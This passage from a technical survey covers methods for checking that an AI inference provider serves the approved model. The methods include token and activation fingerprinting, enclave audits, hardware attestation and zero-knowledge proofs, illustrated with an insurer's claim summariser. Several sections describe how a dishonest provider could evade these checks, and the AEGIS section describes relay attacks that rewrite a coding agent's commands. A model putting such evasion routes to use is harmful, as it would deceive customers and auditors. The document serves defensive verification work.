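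Accepting more set-ups as honest makes small changes harder to detect. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on different serving software, its margins were about as large as those from the 8-bit storage change. The researchers excluded that software from their main honest group, but another customer could reasonably accept it. With the same chip and software on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small temperature change.

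A dishonest provider could more easily defeat a simpler test that only measures how improbable the reply is on average. The researchers lowered the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its average matched the honest model's, and the simpler test then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, because a fixed seed usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position.

The provider has to cooperate a little by accepting a seed with each request and using a token-picking procedure that the verifier can reproduce. vLLM supports both, but a provider with its own procedure would have to disclose it. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

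Generating text at a temperature of zero uses no random numbers, so a customer can check an open-weight host today without a shared seed. The researchers did this with five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to a 16-bit reference and Silicon Flow's to an 8-bit one, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference does not necessarily mean that a host has weakened the model.

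The insurer's summariser runs at a temperature of 0.2, so a check at temperature zero would test different requests from the ones the insurer relies on. The check would still catch most accidental faults, but a dishonest provider could evade it by serving the approved model only when the temperature is zero.

### Comparing internal values

A model's activations are the numbers that its layers calculate while processing text. Comparing activations detects small changes faster than comparing tokens, because two tokens can match even when the underlying calculations differ. In Activation-DiFR, also from *DiFR*, the provider sends a compressed version of the activations with the reply.

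Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, per token at its final layer. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to build the same random projection, which condenses each list of activations into as few as two numbers. The verifier runs the trusted copy over the text, condenses its own activations and measures the distance between its short list and the provider's. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the two full lists are close, the short ones should be too.

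Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from just two tokens. It also works without a shared sampling seed, but the provider has to modify its serving software to save and send the values.

An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), makes its fingerprint from only the 128 largest activations in the final layer, taken once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them less than small ones. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need.

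The verifier finds the 128 largest values in its own run and compares them with the polynomial. Across different chips and software, honest runs differed in the rough size of at most 28 values. When the researchers added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 values differed. With the limit set at 38 differing values, TOPLOC made no mistakes in tests with different models, altered prompts, and 16-bit in place of 32-bit arithmetic.

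Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small. According to *DiFR*, TOPLOC's single fixed limit fails to detect quantisation, but its fingerprints work well with a limit tuned to the model. Activation-DiFR matched the accuracy of this tuned version while sending 25% to 75% less data.

Both kinds of fingerprint have the same loophole. A provider could write the summary with a cheap model, run the approved model once over the finished text, and send the resulting activations, which would match. Reading a finished text costs much less than generating it, so *DiFR* seems too optimistic when it argues that still having to run the approved model removes the provider's incentive to cheat. A customer that wants to rule this out should also use Token-DiFR, which checks how the provider chose the tokens.

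#### A check for customers without a large computer

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that does not require the customer to run the model. A trusted platform trains a small network to infer certain facts about a prompt, such as which words it contains, from the approved model's activations. For each request, the provider returns a condensed version of the activations, about 4 kilobytes in size. The customer's software checks in under a hundredth of a second whether the small network gets the facts right. If the activations came from a different model, the network should get them wrong.

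The check wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of honest responses and accepted fewer than 3% of substitutes. In a first version, a provider could calculate passing numbers without running any language model, and this attack worked 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore added a secret that the platform gives to customers. Ong and colleagues object that a provider could obtain a secret by becoming a customer. The activations also reflect how the model processed the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about which model wrote the answer.

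### Auditing models whose weights are secret

Two projects from 2026 try to extend recomputation to closed models. In both, the provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The recomputation then runs on the provider's side in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, divide the model's layers into blocks. While answering a request, the provider stores the values that pass between blocks and sends the customer digests of those values. The customer later picks some blocks, and the enclave recomputes them and reports whether the results agree. The provider cannot know in advance which blocks will be picked.

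For the two language models tested, this added 4% to 15% to response times and required about 1 to 4 megabytes of storage per request. Each check took 6 to 27 seconds. Replacing the whole model would change every block, so any check should expose it. If the provider altered only one of ten blocks, a customer that checked two at random would find the change a fifth of the time.

The main drawback of this check is that providers have to give up efficient 16-bit arithmetic. Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors at 16 bits could be as large as deliberate changes that altered the model's output, so they recommend at least 32 bits. Many providers serve models at 16 bits and would need more memory and computing power to offer the check.

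*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets the provider keep 16-bit arithmetic. An auditor sends requests while posing as an ordinary user, then reveals its identity and demands a check. The provider has already committed to the token scores from the original run. The enclave recomputes those scores at 32 bits for the same tokens and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at about 0.02% of tokens in the honest service, 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B answered. With a limit strict enough to keep estimated false alarms below one in 100,000 requests, the method caught 42% to 99% of responses from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those computed at 8 bits. A pass is therefore weak evidence of the precision used for one disputed summary, so the auditor has to check many requests.

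Saving the scores slowed the service by 1% or less, but recomputing an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it. Guo and colleagues say their framework works without trusted hardware, yet their prototype uses an Intel enclave. A cryptographic proof, such as the one Song proposes for closed models, could replace the enclave, but such proofs are usually much slower to produce.

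A commitment also does not show that the hidden weights belong to the advertised model. The insurer could partly solve this by auditing some responses during its acceptance tests. Later audits against the same commitment would show whether the provider was still using the weights the insurer had tested.

### Removing the noise

If honest runs always matched exactly, the verifier could compare two digests and would not need a tolerance. *DiFR* reports that Thinking Machines Lab has shown that special low-level code can remove much of the variation between runs, but only if both sides use the same serving software and type of chip.

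Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, makes a model's output independent of the chip by converting the model to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. A small Qwen model produced identical output scores on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server chip. When GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, ran across three machines, its seven-token answer matched a single machine's result exactly at all 46 layers.

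That answer took more than ten minutes, partly because the machines had to exchange data over a network. Karim does not claim any speed advantage over ordinary arithmetic, even on one machine. The converted model also differs slightly from the original, so the insurer would have to test and approve it separately. On a 512-token test, the converted small Qwen model's top choice matched the original's at 509 positions.

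Results can still change with the way the server groups its work. In particular, processing a finished text in one pass can give slightly different numbers from generating it step by step. A verifier that needs an exact match therefore cannot use the one-pass method, even though it takes less computation. Karim reports that Barry's DetLLM project avoids this problem in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Karim leaves a full procedure for catching a dishonest server to future work.

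### Who can rerun a response

Customers of open-weight models can use Token-DiFR if they can run the model or pay someone they trust to do so. The insurer already has the claims and summaries, so it would need only the seeds and the provider's exact settings. Rechecking a small sample would cost little, since generating a million tokens costs only a few dollars.

Model makers can use the same methods to check the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI compared hosts of its Kimi K2 model with a reference version and found that some were only 61% to 72% similar in how they called tools. Rerunning individual responses could help Moonshot find out why. A provider can also recheck its own traffic to catch faulty servers or an engineer's unapproved change, even for closed models, because it holds the weights.

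An ordinary customer of a closed model cannot recompute a response, so the customer has to persuade the provider either to give an independent auditor access to the weights or to support checks inside an enclave.

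## Hardware attestation of the serving machine

In hardware attestation, a chip in the provider's server signs a statement of which software and data the machine has loaded, using a key that the provider cannot read. Nobody has to run the model a second time, and the insurer could check the statement before sending a claim, without a copy of the model or a large computer of its own.

### Trusted execution environments

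The signed statement comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the machine. The enclaves used for recomputation are one kind of TEE. The hardware encrypts a TEE's memory and stops all other software on the machine, including its operating system, from reading or changing that memory. The provider's staff can still switch the machine off or refuse to pass on requests, but they can't edit the program inside while it runs.

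Cai and colleagues explain that a large language model service needs this protection on both the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations, and the main processor, which still runs the main program. On the main processor, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the GPU.

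A TEE proves what it is running through remote attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the basic form:

attestation = Sign(chip's secret key; digest of the code, nonce)

The chip maker builds the secret key material into the chip. Anyone with the maker's public certificates can check the signature.

### The chain of evidence

For the insurer's summariser, the full chain would work like this:

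1. As the machine starts, the chip computes digests of the firmware, the operating system's core and the start-up settings. These digests are called measurements.
2. The weights load from disk later, so the chip does not measure them. The software that the chip has measured computes their digest instead.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the weights' digest, together with the insurer's nonce and the public key that the TEE will use for its encrypted connection.
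4. The insurer's software verifies the signature and compares the digests with published values. If everything matches, it encrypts the claim with the key from the report and sends it.

Each link prevents a different kind of cheating:

| Link | What it adds | What the provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured software | The machine runs the published serving program | Run a program that falsifies every later check |
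| Weights' digest | That program loaded the approved weights | Run the published program with a cheaper model |
| System prompt and settings | The model received the approved instructions and defaults | Add a hidden instruction, or quantise the weights while loading them |
| Nonce | The report is new | Reuse a report from before a change |
| Connection's key | The claim goes to the machine in the report | Show a report from one machine and answer from another |
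| Router | The evidence covers the whole path to the model | Attest the machine at the front and send requests to an unattested one behind it |

The system prompt is the easiest part for providers to overlook, because it may be stored in a database outside the measured software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reports that Microsoft's confidential inference service addresses this by publishing a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. If the insurer writes the whole prompt itself, it needs to know only that the measured software adds nothing to it.

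#### Weights that load after start-up

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, describes one way to include the weights in the attestation. Its software divides the weight files into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of all the blocks into a single digest.

Suppose a file has four blocks, A, B, C and D. The software computes a digest of each block, then a digest of the pair A and B, another of the pair C and D, and then a digest of those two digests, called the root. To check block C later, the server needs only the digest of D, the combined digest of A and B, and the root. If a single bit of C has changed, the calculation gives a different root.

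Tinfoil puts the root hash in the start-up settings, so the chip's measurements cover it. The Linux component dm-verity then checks each block as the server reads it from disk and returns an error if the block does not match. The attestation therefore commits the machine to particular weights before it loads them. The block checks also catch a file that someone replaces after a signature check.

The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the files, since every 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte digest. In Tinfoil's worst-case test, reading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the checks. This delay normally occurs only when a server starts, because the weights then stay in GPU memory. The checks no longer run there, so the TEE has to protect the weights.

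### How one deployed service works

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* sets out how the company connects these links in its public service. The process starts well before a customer sends a request:

1. Tinfoil writes a configuration file that lists the root for the weights, the serving software and the version of the virtual machine. It publishes the file on GitHub.
2. An automated job on GitHub builds the release and calculates the measurements that a machine running it should produce. The job signs them through Sigstore, the signing service that some model makers use, which adds them to its public log.
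3. When a server starts, the chip measures its firmware and operating system. The start-up program checks the configuration file against a digest in the measured settings and sets up dm-verity for the weights.
4. The start-up program also checks an attestation from each NVIDIA GPU. If a GPU is not in confidential mode, the server does not start.
5. The customer's copy of Tinfoil's software fetches the server's attestation and the matching log entry. It checks the first against the chip maker's root certificate and the second against Sigstore's, and it refuses to connect if the measurements differ.

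The public log prevents Tinfoil from secretly giving one customer different software, because the customer's program accepts only measurements that appear in the log. Tinfoil acknowledges that the log shows which program GitHub built, but not that the program matches the published source code. Tinfoil therefore makes the virtual machine's image reproducible, so an outside auditor can rebuild it and compare the result.

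Every Tinfoil server also puts a digest of its attestation report in its web certificate. Certificate authorities record these certificates in public logs, which creates a public record of every time a server started. Tinfoil does not yet offer a supported tool for searching that record.

#### The router and new releases

Customers normally connect to a router, which runs in its own TEE and passes each request to a server for the requested model. The customer's software checks the router, and the router checks the model servers. The router's measured code contains a fixed list that maps each model name to one GitHub repository, so Tinfoil cannot change the mapping without publishing a new router.

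However, the router accepts the latest release from the assigned repository. If Tinfoil published a release there that replaced the insurer's 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones, the router would apparently accept it and the insurer's software would connect as usual, although the change would appear in the public log.

The insurer can guard against this by reading a list that the router serves from inside its TEE. The list gives each model's current release and expected measurement, so the insurer's software could stop sending claims when the release is not the one the insurer approved. Tinfoil is also testing a feature that lets customers require an exact release. To apply that requirement to the weights, the insurer would have to check the model's server directly, but those servers restrict incoming connections. The insurer should also avoid the model name "auto", which lets the router choose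 a model.

Each Tinfoil server requests its attestation report when it starts, before the insurer has connected, so the report cannot contain the insurer's nonce. The connection's key provides much of the protection that a nonce would. Each server creates a new private key at start-up and keeps it inside the TEE, so someone replaying an old report could not complete the encrypted connection. The feature in testing adds separate freshness checks, which by default accept evidence up to seven days old.

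Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a larger service built on similar principles, handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software.

### Attesting a session and binding one response

In the checks described so far, the insurer verifies a machine, opens an encrypted connection to it and knows that every reply on that connection came from the verified software. This is good evidence for the insurer at the time, but it is hard to show to anyone else. Both ends of an encrypted web connection hold the same session keys, so the insurer could have written the replies in a saved transcript itself.

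If a policyholder disputes a claim summary six months later, the insurer needs a signature on the response. The TEE can create a signing key, include the public half in its attestation report and use the private half to sign a record of each request. In Duddu and He's design, a single signature covers the digest of the model, the input, the system prompt and the output. This prevents a provider from pairing the output of one request with the input of another, which separate signatures would allow.

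Bicakci proposes a similar record for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The record contains digests of the original application and of the cleaned-up text the model read, a measurement covering the model and scoring rules, the time, and the signed output. An appeals board could then check which model and rules the agency had used without seeing either. With an equivalent record, the insurer could show that the approved model had summarised this particular claim.

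The signed receipts Guan designed for AI services tie a request to a response, but they do not prove which weights ran. If the signing key could be used only by attested software, the receipts could also provide evidence of which weights ran.

Tinfoil attests sessions. Each response includes a header naming the server that produced it, which is useful for the insurer's records but doesn't prove which server answered. When a customer sends requests through its own proxy, Tinfoil can encrypt the request and response bodies while leaving the headers readable, so the proxy could presumably alter the header.

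A signature on the finished response also arrives too late for some uses. A coding agent may start running a command before the model has finished its reply, so it needs to check the machine first. An insurer that saves summaries for its files has time to check both the machine and the signature.

### The effect on speed

Attestation itself happens once per connection. Most of the running cost comes from encrypting the data that moves between chips. Three sets of tests compared the same hardware with the protection on and off:

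| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one request at a time | One H100 | Llama 3 8B | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues, 64 requests at once | One H100 | Llama 3 8B | 2.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |

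The H100 is an NVIDIA GPU from the Hopper generation, and the B200 is from the newer Blackwell generation. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower throughput. The losses in the table are percentages of normal throughput, the method Cai and colleagues use.

Users would also wait longer for a reply to begin. In Cai and colleagues' test, the delay before the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request at a time, and from 68 to 79 milliseconds with 64 at a time. Wang and colleagues measured increases of 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. They suggest that operators of similar single-GPU services start by reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. The protected Qwen service reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 for the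 unprotected one.

The much lower figures for the B200 depend on careful set-up. In Asad and Grunseid (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, standard serving software lost 30% to 40% of its throughput, mainly because each command from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In a simulated model that needed about 181 commands for each generation step, the protected version took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. Combining the commands into a single package reduced this to 1.04 times.

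Using more GPUs can increase the slowdown again, because they encrypt the data they exchange. The three tests used different models, software and loads, so the newer chip may not account for all of the improvement. Still, with a loss of only a few per cent, speed alone is no longer a convincing reason for a provider to refuse.

### Closed weights

A provider can attest a closed model by publishing only a digest of its weights, which the customer checks against the digest in every attestation. Tinfoil offers this for private models and can keep the weights secret even from itself by encrypting the disk and releasing the key only to an attested TEE. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes design principles for a system that protects a model's weights during use, with a signed attestation that the machine is running the expected code.

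The insurer can record the digest during its acceptance tests on the attested service and check later that it has not changed, as with the commitments used in recomputation. But *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that the customer learns only that something with that digest is running and has to trust the developer for the rest.

Imamura's proposal is to test the hidden weights inside a TEE and tie the result to their digest. For a language model, it would work as follows:

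1. An audit program, whose code is public, runs in a TEE with a suitable GPU. The developer gives it the secret weights.
2. The program computes the weights' digest and runs an agreed test, such as a benchmark of how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in documents.
3. The chip signs a certificate containing the digest, the test's configuration and the score.
4. Later, the serving machine attests its open-source serving program, which computes the digest of the weights it has loaded.
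5. The customer checks both attestations and compares the digests. If they match, the weights now in use are the ones that earned the score.

The insurer could ask for a test of whether the model keeps policy exclusions in its summaries. The developer could not reuse the certificate for a 4-bit copy stored as a separate file, because the digests would not match. The score might not apply if the service used a different system prompt from the test, so the insurer would need attestation of the prompt too.

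A developer could also run many tests and show customers only the good results. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the test in advance instead of accepting whichever certificates the developer offers. The method is at an early stage. Imamura's prototype checked a Python script with a security scanner on an Intel processor and did not test a language model.

### Attested routers

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, a router they built that handles requests and replies inside a TEE, so the relay's operator cannot read or rewrite them. The operator still manages accounts and billing outside the TEE.

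Before sending a request, a small program on the customer's computer sends a nonce to the TEE. The attestation it gets back must contain that nonce, the expected measurement and a digest of the connection's certificate. The router then forwards the request body unchanged and returns the provider's reply byte for byte. Its measured code includes a list of permitted destinations, so the operator can choose among them but cannot add others.

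Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack, including rewriting a command that a coding agent was about to run and searching the traffic for passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. In another test, the operator's records listed a different model from the one the customer requested, but the request still went out unaltered.

AEGIS added about 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without a TEE. It added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request. Opening an attested connection took another 12 milliseconds.

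AEGIS limits its request-handling code to 851 lines so that customers can review it. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a small test version and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but faults planted for a test may be easier to find than faults a dishonest developer has tried to hide.

An attested router does not show what the provider behind it ran. Xie and colleagues assume the provider is honest, and AEGIS identifies it only by its ordinary web certificate. If the insurer's provider answered with a 4-bit copy of the summariser, AEGIS would deliver that answer unaltered and every check would pass. The operator also chooses among the permitted providers, so the insurer should make sure the list contains only hosts it has approved.

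Attestation can cover the whole path if the provider's machine also supports it and the router forwards requests only to attested machines. Tinfoil's router already does this for the company's own servers. Xie and colleagues leave it as future work.

### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation shows which code ran, but that code may still be bad. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs could discard the most probable next token, and a server with such a bug in its published software would pass attestation. Bicakci likewise warns that attestation does not certify a good decision. Attestation works much better against unapproved changes. If a provider includes its system prompt in the measurements, an engineer's unapproved edit to the prompt will cause customers' software to refuse the connection.

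The evidence also depends on the chip maker's keys, which is the main objection from designers of cryptographic proofs. Tinfoil (2025) lists the hardware manufacturer among the parties its customers must still trust. Researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys that would let them forge reports. Intel and AMD reply that these features are not designed to prevent physical attacks. Imamura therefore suggests running TEEs in the data centre of a neutral cloud company that has no reason to cheat either side. An insurer whose provider owns its servers should give the attestation less weight.

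Users can conclude less from attestation when one company both makes the chips and runs the service. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys for Private Cloud Compute. Apple may now depend on NVIDIA's keys as well, since Stan's *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (2026) reports that the new Siri runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Even an attested service relies partly on documentary controls. Apple (2026), for example, publishes an assurance report from the accountants Ernst & Young on the system that prepares these servers for use.

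Finally, the provider has to own suitable hardware and agree to offer attestation. Imamura names NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations as GPUs with the necessary features, but not every AI chip has equivalent features. If the insurer's provider moved the summariser to a chip without them, the insurer could no longer attest the model's calculations, even if the weights and settings stayed the same.

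## Cryptographic proofs of a single response

A cryptographic proof gives the insurer evidence about one claim summary without relying on a trusted copy of the model or a chip maker's keys. After writing the summary, the provider computes the proof and sends it to the insurer, which can check it on an ordinary computer in milliseconds or seconds. Making the proof, however, takes far more computing power than writing the summary.

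### What the provider proves

The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The insurer sends a claim and the provider returns a summary, as usual.
3. The provider makes a proof that the committed weights, applied to this claim, produce this summary.
4. The insurer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the claim, the summary and the published design of the model.

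If *C* is the commitment, *x* the request and *y* the response, the provider proves this statement:

There are weights *W* such that commit(*W*) = *C* and model(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

If the provider used other weights and got a different summary, the statement is false, and the provider has almost no chance of making a proof that passes. If the model picks tokens at random, the statement must also fix the random seed.

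Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a defence against a routing service that secretly swaps models to save money, or an attacker who alters the reply on its way to the user. Neither could produce a valid proof for the changed text. The insurer can also store the proof and give it to a policyholder or a court to check independently.

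### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. A method named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds can check the result in much less time than it takes to do the multiplication.

Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Once the provider has committed itself to this answer, the insurer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and calculates:

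- *B* × (3, 5) = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)
- *A* × (45, 61) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)
- *C* × (3, 5) = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379)

The last two results match, so the insurer accepts *C*. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last line would have given 384 instead of 379. A wrong answer passes only if the random numbers cancel the error. When the insurer draws them from about 2⁶⁴ possible values, the chance that a wrong answer passes is at most about one in 18 quintillion.

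The check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. But the insurer still needs *B*, which in a language model would be the weights.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

With the sum-check protocol, the insurer does not need to hold the weights. The provider can prove the total of a very long list of numbers while the insurer looks at only one value derived from the list.

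Take a list of four numbers, 2, 3, 5 and 7, which the provider has committed to. The formula *f*(*a*, *b*) = 2 + 3*a* + *b* + *ab* produces all four when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. The provider claims that they add up to 17, and the two sides proceed as follows:

1. The provider adds up *f* over both values of *b*, leaving *a* open, and sends the result, 5 + 7*a*. The insurer checks that the values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 add up to 17, which they do (5 + 12).
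2. The insurer picks a random *a*, say 4. The claim is now that the remaining sum is 5 + 7×4 = 33.
3. The provider sends *f*(4, *b*) = 14 + 5*b*. The insurer checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 33 (14 + 19).
4. The insurer picks a random *b*, say 10, which gives 64. The provider opens its commitment to show that *f*(4, 10) really is 64.

A provider that claimed 18 would have to send a false line in the first step, such as 5 + 8*a*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random point the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. At *a* = 4 it gives 37 instead of 33. The provider then has to send another false line to support the 37, and in the last step its answer fails to match the committed list.

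With four numbers this saves nothing, but a list of a billion numbers needs only about 30 rounds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the method extends to a model. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so sum-check applies to it directly. Each check ends with two values the provider must justify. One comes from the weights, and the provider justifies it by opening the commitment. The other comes from the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so it becomes the claim for the next check. The checks therefore run backwards from the response to the request, which the insurer already has.

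Some operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as sums. For these, the two sides agree on a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

The provider can make the whole proof alone, without the insurer staying online to supply random numbers. It calculates each number from a digest of everything it has sent so far, and it cannot predict or control that digest.

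### What zero knowledge adds

The messages in a plain sum-check leak information. The line 5 + 7*a* shows that the first two numbers in the list add up to 5 and the last two to 12. After enough proofs, an observer could learn a lot about the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof hides this by mixing in fresh random numbers that cancel out when the verifier does its checks. The standard test is whether someone who has never seen the weights could fake a set of messages that looks the same as a real one. If so, the real messages cannot have revealed anything about the weights. (The fake messages don't let anyone cheat, because making them requires knowing the random challenges in advance.)

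The maker of a closed model needs this protection for its weights. The insurer's summariser is open-weight, so it has no secret weights, but the insurer may want to hide the claim from an outside auditor. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the auditor can check a proof while seeing only a commitment to the request. The provider still reads the claim in full, because "zero knowledge" limits only what the person checking the proof learns.

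### What proofs cost

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving is slow. AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use whole numbers of between 31 and about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and the provider has to commit to all of them. At larger sizes, this data may not fit in the chip's memory, so the machine spends time moving it in and out.

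In 2024, zkLLM proved that a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters was computed correctly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved all the tokens of a generated reply together, though for much smaller models. NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer and links them with digests, so several machines can work on the proofs at once. FlashProve, which Anthropic released with outside researchers in November 2026, handles a model with 400 billion parameters.

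| System | Model | Hardware | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds | One pass over a 2,048-token prompt |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 174 | Tokens proved per minute |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 86 | Tokens proved per minute |
| NanoZK (2026) | One layer of a GPT-2-style model, 128 numbers wide | One Xeon CPU | 94.2 seconds | One layer, excluding set-up |
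| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | H100 GPUs | 71 to 93 | Multiple of ordinary prefill time, per GPU |

The units differ, so the table does not rank the systems. Even where the units match, Xia and colleagues warn that published figures are based on different security levels, number formats and input lengths.

Gailly and colleagues report that checking a DeepProve proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and that spreading the proving over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. The NanoZK figure is for a layer much narrower than GPT-2's, which is 768 numbers wide. At a width of 256, proving a full layer needed more than the test machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. Wang projects that proving each GPT-2 layer on a GPU would take about 68 seconds, but has not measured it.

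FlashProve's multiple is relative to prefill, the stage in which a model reads text in one pass before it starts to generate, on a server with eight H100s. Song takes the multiple from FlashProve's technical report. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95. Generating text takes longer than reading it, so the multiple would be lower if the baseline were the time needed for a full reply.

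*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second on one H100. At that rate, a claim and summary totalling 2,000 tokens would take about 18 seconds to prove. According to *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, each FlashProve proof is about 18.8 megabytes. An insurer that kept proofs for 10,000 summaries would need about 188 gigabytes of storage.

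The insurer could wait until it has received a day's summaries and then ask the provider to prove only a random 1% of them. With FlashProve, this would add slightly less than one prefill of computation per response on average. A dishonest provider can try to recognise black-box tests and answer them with the right model, but here it learns which responses it must prove only after it has sent them. The insurer could also ask for a proof of any summary it disputes, provided the contract requires the provider to keep whatever it needs to produce one.

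### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Most systems prove the output of a slightly different model from the one providers normally serve. Servers calculate in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant figures and rounds after most steps, whereas proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers. FlashProve therefore converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, with tables for the difficult operations, and the other three systems make a similar conversion.

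The converted model can be accurate on average. Wang found that NanoZK's tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001. But the proof has to match the exact response, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes next. Song reports that in SLP, another system from 2026, the converted model's top choice matched the original's about 85% of the time. If each token matched independently at that rate, a ten-token passage would match in full about a fifth of the time.

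This leaves the provider with two options. It can serve the whole-number model, but then it gives up its usual fast software, and the insurer should test and approve that version. Or it can serve the ordinary model and make proofs with the whole-number one, but then an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove its own response, and the insurer cannot tell this from cheating.

Failed proofs can also leak secrets, because whether a proof fails depends on the model's hidden calculations. Song shows that even if those calculations made the proof fail for only about one response in a million, an attacker who sent a million requests could learn something from which ones failed.

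### Sampling the real computation

Song's FlashProve-Next, which is separate from Anthropic's project despite its name, keeps the floating-point model and checks random samples of what the server actually calculated. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights it has deployed, their number formats, any hidden system prompt and the rule for picking tokens. The commitment also sets a limit on the rounding error of each kind of operation.
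2. The server answers requests in its normal way, while added software records the numbers that go into and come out of each large operation.
3. When the response is complete, the provider commits to the whole record.
4. A digest of the request, the response and this commitment determines which parts of the record to check. The more computing a part needs, the more likely it is to come up.
5. For each chosen part, the provider proves that the recorded output is within the rounding limit of the exact result for the recorded input.
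6. For each chosen token, it proves that the committed rule could have picked that token, allowing for rounding.

Each check starts from the numbers the server recorded, so rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer. The provider also has to use settings that keep honest results within its own limits. In tests with a default setting of PyTorch, a common AI library, some honest results exceeded those limits by a factor of up to 39. Changing that setting and calculating the final scores more precisely reduced a small model's throughput by 1% to 3%. With suitable settings, none of about 393,000 honestly computed parts failed.

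#### Why 315 samples

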